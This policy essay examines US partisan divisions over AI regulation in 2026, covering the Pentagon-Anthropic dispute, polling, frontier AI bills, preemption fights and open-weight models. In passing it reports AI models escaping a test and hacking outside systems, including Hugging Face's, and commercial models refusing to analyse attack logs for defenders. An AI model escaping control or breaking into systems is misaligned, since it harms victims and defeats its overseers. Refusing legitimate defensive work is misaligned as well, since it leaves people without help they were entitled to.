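Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes that case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but can't build itself into military systems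 and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight a war. The institute adds that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage.

Both sides say they reject the uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out. They disagree about whether the law is enough to prevent those uses and whether a company may add its own limits.

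On February 27 Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for cases where an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On February 26 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said he was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was bullying the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

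Two days before Trump's post, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans in the survey wanted a human always to make the final decision to use lethal force. In 2021 and 2022, Democratic and Republican state legislators had been 36 points apart on the risks of autonomous weapons. Both results can be right, because a person can think autonomous weapons are worth having and still want a human to decide when they kill.

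Among the public, Republicans and Democrats agreed on keeping a human in charge of lethal force, but they took opposite sides on whether the government may force a company to comply. Among Republicans, 54% supported using emergency laws for this and 29% opposed it, while among Democrats 28% supported it and 57% opposed it.

The division looked even sharper two weeks later. In a poll of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, reported in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. In February, Republicans who knew of the dispute had been more evenly divided about penalizing the company, with 44% calling it necessary and 39% calling it overreach.

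The change can't be confidently attributed to Trump's post, because Change Research asked a different question of a different sample, and naming Hegseth gave respondents an elite cue. The February split over emergency laws also came before the post, though after the press had reported Hegseth's threats. At most, national leaders taking sides is a likely trigger of division. Jacobson and colleagues had little chance to observe this because they studied state bills that few people outside the legislature were following.

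Judges have also disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court noted that a Pentagon official was still negotiating after the designation and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree.

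Positions in the legal fight did not always follow party lines. Karen Henderson, the appeals judge who dissented, is a Republican appointee. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

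Many Republicans worry about surveillance in particular. In the February poll, 45% of them thought AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 40% thought it necessary for safety. Demand Progress (2026), a progressive campaign group, found in March that only 17% of Republicans wanted Congress to renew certain warrantless surveillance powers without reforms. The group has an interest in that result, but ITIF reports a similar one. In its poll, 71% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment.

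## Is the regulation of frontier AI a partisan question?

The regulation of frontier AI is not yet a partisan question, though it has moved that way. In July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a House bill to regulate frontier models. By December Congress had three serious proposals, and only one of their five lead sponsors was a Republican. Most of the fights in between were within the parties, and the longest-running one was about which level of government should make the rules.

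The harms at issue are very large, and most have never happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 lists their sources as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls, usually called loss of control. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

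Small differences in such definitions can change which harms a law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California's and New York's laws require the harm to come from a single incident, while a House draft of June 2026 did not. If a model helped criminals carry out 30 unrelated cyberattacks costing $50 million each, the damage would total $1.5 billion, but no single incident would reach the states' threshold.

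### Three disputes that often pass for one

Whether the risk is real is a question of fact, so it is neither a valence issue nor a position issue. Preventing a catastrophe is a valence issue, since no politician wants a biological attack. But a voter who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give anything up to avoid it. In September 2026, majorities of both parties' voters told Politico's pollsters that the danger was at least moderate. While Politico was conducting the poll, Trump gave his supporters the opposite cue, calling AI taking over the world a "HOAX" in a September 14 post (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

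Whether binding rules are needed is a position issue. Politicians disagree about how strict to be. They have proposed, roughly from loosest to strictest, voluntary promises, published safety plans, compulsory audits, government licences and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Whether the states or Washington should make the rules is also a position issue, but people's positions on it are unstable because they depend on what each level of government is expected to do. Someone who wants strict rules will side with the states while Congress passes nothing, and may switch once Congress looks ready to pass something strict. Someone who wants few rules has the opposite incentives. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier models and a year later drafted a federal bill that would override it.

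### Democrats against Democrats

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill on frontier models to reach a governor's desk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it in 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

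California's senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. Nancy Pelosi later opposed the bill, and eight of California's other Democrats in Congress asked Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, to veto it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump at the time, supported it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

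State legislators responded with less demanding bills, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says moved from liability towards transparency in California, New York and Michigan by requiring large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing risks. Newsom signed California's version, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require outside audits.

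Party votes in California are hard to interpret because Democrats hold such large majorities. New York's RAISE Act is a somewhat better test. It passed the state senate by 58 to 1 and the assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. Even if every Democrat voted for it, at least 16 Republicans in each chamber must have as well. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

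In both states, a Democratic governor stopped or softened a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed, but accepted a requirement that developers publish safety plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on such safety frameworks, even as the federal government fought state regulation. Disclosure is the easiest rule to agree on, as in Illinois, where both parties accepted notice and consent in hiring, but it does not settle the harder question of who may stop a dangerous model.

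### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The Senate could pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions concerned federal money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Commerce Committee therefore made the moratorium a condition of broadband grants, so a state that wanted the grants would have to stop regulating AI.

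Seventeen Republican governors objected to the provision. After a compromise on a five-year version collapsed, Marsha Blackburn moved to strike the whole provision, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

That vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to strike it once he saw that it would lose, and some of his allies probably did the same. The moratorium also came with no federal rules to replace the states' own, so a senator could reject it and still support preemption as part of a national law.

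Republican leaders tried preemption again that winter, in the annual defense bill, but dropped it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, called it controversial and said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from them. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

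The White House has since asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that, under the proposal, states could still protect children, prevent fraud and decide how their own police and schools use AI. They could not regulate model development, which the White House considers an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security.

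The argument for preemption is serious because a model trained in California goes on sale in every state on the same day, and a developer cannot easily build one version for New York and another for California. The strictest large state could end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has produced nothing to replace them, so preemption would in practice mean no rules. Five House Democrats, joined by no Republicans, introduced a bill to repeal Trump's order so that states can keep enacting safeguards (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*).

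### What changed in 2026

The administration's attitude began to change in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at cyberattacks than any before it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit new frontier models for a voluntary 30-day federal review. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was still skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

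Days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said it would not work because it left out too many issues. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless its authors narrowed the preemption.

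On July 23, the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covered only the part of the draft about the most advanced models. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with the size of the developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, welcomed the bill. It said the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

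That month, an OpenAI model had hacked into another organization's systems. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The bill would also let the government order a shutdown itself (Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026)). More incidents followed over the summer, some involving groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten humanity's survival.

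Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the sponsors of the GUARD Act, used the moment to demand a vote on another of their bills, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and draw up containment plans. If testing suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would have to draft options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this clause perhaps the most controversial. Hawley is a Republican, and few senators in his party have backed an idea further from its usual view of private enterprise.

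They did not get their vote. Solender reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before the election and warned against smothering innovation. Prospects in the Senate were no better. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Associated Press interviews in which members of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance, although the heads of several AI companies were asking for rules. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

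*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Speaker largely controls which bills get a vote, so a bill with wide support can stall in the House, as it can in the Senate. Suppose the House has 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, and all the Democrats and 70 of the Republicans support a bill. The bill has 285 votes, nearly two-thirds of the House, but 150 Republicans oppose it, and by custom a Speaker avoids holding votes on bills that most of his own party opposes. A split within the majority party can therefore block a bill as effectively as a split between the parties.

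On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. The accord's commitments are voluntary. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Trump has moved towards the audits that Democrats wanted without accepting that a law should require them.

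The Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will take control of Congress in January.

### Three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals under consideration at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

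| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Chamber | House | Senate | House |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |

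Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at designing viruses. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organization would evaluate the model and the regulator could block it. Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release it until the government approved. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test it before the company used it even internally, which matters if the danger is that the model escapes from its developer.

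The SAFE AI Act also goes further by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which they call a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

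Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, though it sounds like the biggest break with current policy. If so, the parties disagree less about whether the government may hold back a model than about whether Congress should write that power into law. Companies could then rely on the law's limits, and the next president could not simply drop it.

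None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Six months earlier, Trahan had put her name to a three-year ban. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor for the states to build on. Federalism gives Maloy, the act's Republican sponsor, a respectable conservative reason to oppose her own president on preemption. She likewise says the act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

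### Who is on each side?

Republicans divide roughly into those who distrust technology companies and those who want to free them from regulation. Hawley belongs to the first group, as does Blackburn on preemption. Johnson and Cruz belong to the second. Obernolte fits neither group very well. He wants binding duties for the largest developers, but wants them to be the same in every state. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him promising companies "clear rules of the road".

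Democrats are less divided, since few now defend leaving AI companies alone. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them in the Senate, wants to ban superintelligence. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the June draft, is founding a caucus for small AI businesses with a South Carolina Republican. Schiff represents California, where many of the companies are based. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says he is glad the biggest companies are asking for regulation, and compares doing nothing to Congress's failure on social media.

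The companies also disagree with one another, and even those that ask for rules want particular ones. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to get a federal court's approval before blocking a model, and would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible, but after the criticism its head of federal affairs said the preemption language was not precise enough and would change.

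Campaign donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation are seeking allies in both parties, which suggests that neither side can count on either party and that this is not an ordinary partisan issue. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It opposes a patchwork of state rules and supports friendly candidates in both parties. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the Democratic sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. On the other side, a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one founded the Public First network to support candidates who favor AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

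Campaign groups have also crossed party lines, though only to a limited extent. On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories include Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, which is conservative. Most of the others are consumer groups, progressive campaigners or AI safety organizations. The letter therefore shows that at least one conservative group supports strict federal rules, but it isn't evidence of wide support among conservative groups.

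### Is it becoming partisan?

There are good reasons to think the regulation of frontier AI is a partisan question. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors in July were Republicans, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The president and the Speaker have both signaled that Republicans should resist. Five Democrats and no Republicans signed on to the bill against Trump's order on state laws.

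The sponsor lists are weaker evidence than they look, though, because there are only five lead sponsors and one more Republican would double the party's number. If Republicans were backing away from regulation, they should have left the strictest bill first. But the SAFE AI Act, the strictest, has a Republican sponsor, and the revised FRONTIER Act, which requires the least of companies, has none. The FRONTIER Act lost its Republican sponsors when its preemption of state laws was removed. Obernolte's reasons may be more complicated, but the order of events suggests that the parties are increasingly divided over who makes the rules more than over whether to have any.

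Members still easily find partners in the other party for narrower measures. In March Jacobs and Beyer introduced a bill on AI model transparency with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. In July Schiff joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a bill to help AI companies share information about security threats, including attempts by foreign rivals to copy their models (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). These bills require less of companies, and the second also addresses threats from foreign rivals, which helps win Republican support.

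Some politicians are already competing over frontier safety as if it were a valence issue, each claiming that their own party can provide it. In essays that Hashim and colleagues describe, Moran advises Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and Trahan tells Democrats they cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails.

Neither chamber of Congress has held a floor vote on any of these bills. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the SAFE AI Act is still only a discussion draft, so the sponsors of all three will have to introduce them in the new Congress, where Democratic leaders can schedule a vote. Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The Democrats will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes, and preemption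 is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return.

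## Who divides over open-weight models, if not the parties?

Companies, security officials and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, but Republicans and Democrats have not taken opposite sides. The Biden administration declined to restrict open-weight models in 2024, and the Trump administration has mostly encouraged them. Pollsters have seldom asked voters about them.

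Open-weight models also complicate the clearest case of agreement among AI harms. Almost everyone condemns AI-generated CSAM, and offenders have made much of it with image models that anyone can download, but few politicians propose to stop developers from releasing such models.

### What publishing the weights does

A model's weights are its trained parameters. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. Others can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model without monitoring.

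A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep the training data and code secret. The benefits of openness depend on how much the developer shares, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). An outsider who has only the weights can study how the model behaves, but cannot easily find out whether its training data included abuse images.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have disabled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. That is alarming if the model helps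 hackers, but it reassures a business that has built its product on the model.

### Who defends release?

Open-weight models divide much of the technology industry. In July 2026, when Trump officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, companies replied with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

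The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices. They say that more suppliers mean more competition, and that customers who run their own copy control their data and do not depend on one provider. The companies admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think relying on a few closed models is risky too, since those can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

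They could point to an attack that month, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). The attacking models were closed, so keeping their weights secret had not prevented the attack.

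Some defenders of open-weight models care most about national influence. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States banned open models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones, possibly with weaker safeguards. He also thinks China would take an American proposal for joint safety rules more seriously if the rules applied to American models too.

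Axios suggests that a company's view often follows from how it makes money. Nvidia sells chips and gains whenever another model needs them, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they can run. But OpenAI signed the letter, and so did Google, which also offers mostly closed models. They signed only after their absence had become news, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence of what they would support in Congress.

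### Who wants limits?

Anthropic did not sign. In its statement on open weights, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning them, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

On paper, such a rule would apply equally to both kinds of model, but it would probably be harder on open ones. If testers found that a model could help with serious cyberattacks, a closed developer could promise to monitor users and bar suspicious ones, but an open developer could not. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

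Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. That is plausible for software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. Amodei fears that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending a population takes years. A person could accept both arguments and want open models for cybersecurity but not for biology. But one general-purpose model may have both skills, and publishing its weights would release both.

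Security officials have tried to measure how much time defenders have before open models catch up with closed ones. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched leading closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, open models had mostly been six to ten months behind. AISI cautions that these results do not show whether open models will match the larger jump that closed models made in April 2026.

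Open models are also cheaper, which helps criminals as much as start-ups. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has judged that most groups behind cyberattacks, apart from the most capable states, will use or adapt commercial and open-source AI models. It also thinks capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense.

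It is hard to say how much of the harm comes from releasing weights, because attackers can also use commercial models. If criminals carry out 100 attacks with an open model but could have carried out 70 of them with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools, only the other 30 result from the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how large this extra risk is and how well safeguards designed for open models work. Private companies have little incentive to develop those safeguards.

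### How two administrations handled open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the Biden administration's main study of open-weight models. NTIA advised the government against restricting the models then available, but recommended that it gather evidence of risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

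Waiting for evidence works well if models become dangerous gradually, so that problems with one model warn of problems with the next, but badly if one model is suddenly much more capable than the last. If monitors discover six months after release that a model helps novices attack hospitals, they can restrict its successor but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic. "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," it said, as quoted by FedScoop. It said open models could become global standards in business and research, which would give them "geostrategic" value. Some in the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

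By 2026 the most capable open models were mostly Chinese, and the administration was divided over them. In 2025 officials considered several measures, including putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. Colleagues who wanted to protect innovation stopped all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The release in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, revived the idea. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

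The administration then treated openness and theft as separate issues. It defended open models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that after an outcry from Silicon Valley, officials turned from bans to making American models more competitive. As of October, they had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

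In August the White House also left open models out of its voluntary review of new frontier models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The exemption therefore covers models that nobody can withdraw once they are released, unlike the closed models the government asks to test. One defense of the exemption is that closed models are more capable, so new dangers usually appear in them first. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say open models might also face review later if their capabilities jump. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the question of which models it covers among those that remain unclear.

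### Where do politicians stand?

Politicians in both parties seem to worry more about whether a model is Chinese than whether it is open. In a July letter, the Republican senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked the Commerce Department to bar all federal contractors from using Chinese models and to "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" at home (Cotton, 2026). In an August letter, Democratic senators also worried about dependence on Chinese models but blamed the administration, arguing that its unpredictable treatment of American models was giving companies a reason to adopt Chinese open ones (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

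In June 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI tools such as DeepSeek out of federal agencies. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who led it, said government systems could not run on "tools built to serve authoritarian interests" (The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025)). He objected to who built the tools, so his argument would apply equally to a closed Chinese model.

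A measure can affect open-weight models without mentioning them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems, but a developer that had published its weights could shut down only the copies it ran itself. Legislators could therefore agree on a kill switch and later discover that they disagree about open models.

Lobbyists are trying to settle the matter before that happens. In October the conservative Manhattan Institute proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights, which usually means legal protection for those who meet set conditions. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

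### Do voters have a view?

Few polls cover open-weight models, and even fewer break down the results by party. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a floor vote on restricting their release. TIME reported that 2024 polling by the AI Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI, suggested that voters were broadly skeptical of letting companies release powerful models openly.

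A later poll by the institute did break down answers to a related question by party. In it, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models "before they can be widely released" (Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Publishing a model's weights is the widest kind of release, so these respondents might want open models reviewed too. But they could easily have been thinking of a new version of ChatGPT.

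Most voters have probably never considered whether a company should publish its model's weights, so a poll can produce a majority for either side depending on how it words the question. Suppose only 10 voters in 100 have a settled view, which the wording doesn't change, and 4 of them want restrictions. If the pollster mentions terrorists and 70% of the other 90 then favor restrictions, total support is 67%. If the pollster mentions small businesses instead and only 30% of the 90 favor restrictions, total support is 31%.

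Releasing open-weight models is not yet a valence issue or a position issue among voters, because most of them have not formed a preference. A 50–50 poll result would not make it a position issue if most respondents were guessing. But among companies and experts, it is a position issue about means. They all say they want secure computers and broad access to AI, but they support different rules on release.

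### From abuse images to image models

Open image models are important to people who make abuse images. In 2023 the IWF found that offenders favored Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI and its partners had published the year before. A closed service can also produce such images, as the Grok scandal showed, but its owner can change it for every user at once.

Stopping this abuse could mean acting against the offender, a model built for abuse, or general-purpose image models. The further the target is from the offender, the more of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

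| Measure | Who would bear the cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Punish people who make or share abuse images | Offenders | Very little, except over wholly synthetic images |
| Ban models built to produce abuse images | Offenders and people who supply them | Proving what a model is for |
| Make hosting sites remove such models | Hosts, and developers whose models they remove by mistake | Wrongful removal |
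| Require developers to filter training data | Developers, and adults who want lawful sexual images | Cost and censorship |
| Restrict the release of general image models | Artists, researchers, businesses and developers | Loss of lawful uses, and dependence on a few companies |

The objections in the last row come from people who can publicly defend what they do, such as an artist who designs book covers with an open model. She can say that the law should punish the offender, just as opponents of scanning private messages say that police should investigate suspects.

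A restriction would also come too late for the models that offenders already have. That weakens the case for it, but some case remains because new models can make new kinds of abuse material possible. The IWF's analysts linked the surge in abuse videos in 2025 to the arrival of open video models. If developers had kept those models closed, offenders could still have used the older image models, but they might have found video much harder to make. But an American restriction might have left them with foreign video models.

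People who worry about frontier models have not pushed for this restriction either, because they are trying to prevent different harms. Amodei's proposed tests cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a law like that would probably miss an image model small enough to run on a home computer. Child-safety groups and frontier-safety groups both have reasons to distrust open weights, but a law written for one group might do nothing about the other's concerns.

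### Filtered data and duties on hosts

Removing child sexual abuse images from training data is the easiest precaution for both sides to accept, since nobody openly defends keeping them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to captioned pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset's makers withdrew it, then released a cleaned version in 2024.

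Developers on both sides of the argument over open weights have promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data. In April 2024 the child-safety group Thorn announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had accepted safety principles that included this commitment, as had Stability AI, Mistral and Meta, which had all released open models. In 2025 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill to encourage developers to screen their data and give those that did some protection from liability.

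Removing the abuse images is not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Stronger filtering also removes lawful adult material. When Stability AI trained version 2 of Stable Diffusion with far fewer sexual images in late 2022, users complained, and many stayed with version 1.5, which they already had. Filtering can make future models safer without restricting their release, but it doesn't affect the unfiltered models still in circulation. People can also alter a filtered model once they have its weights.

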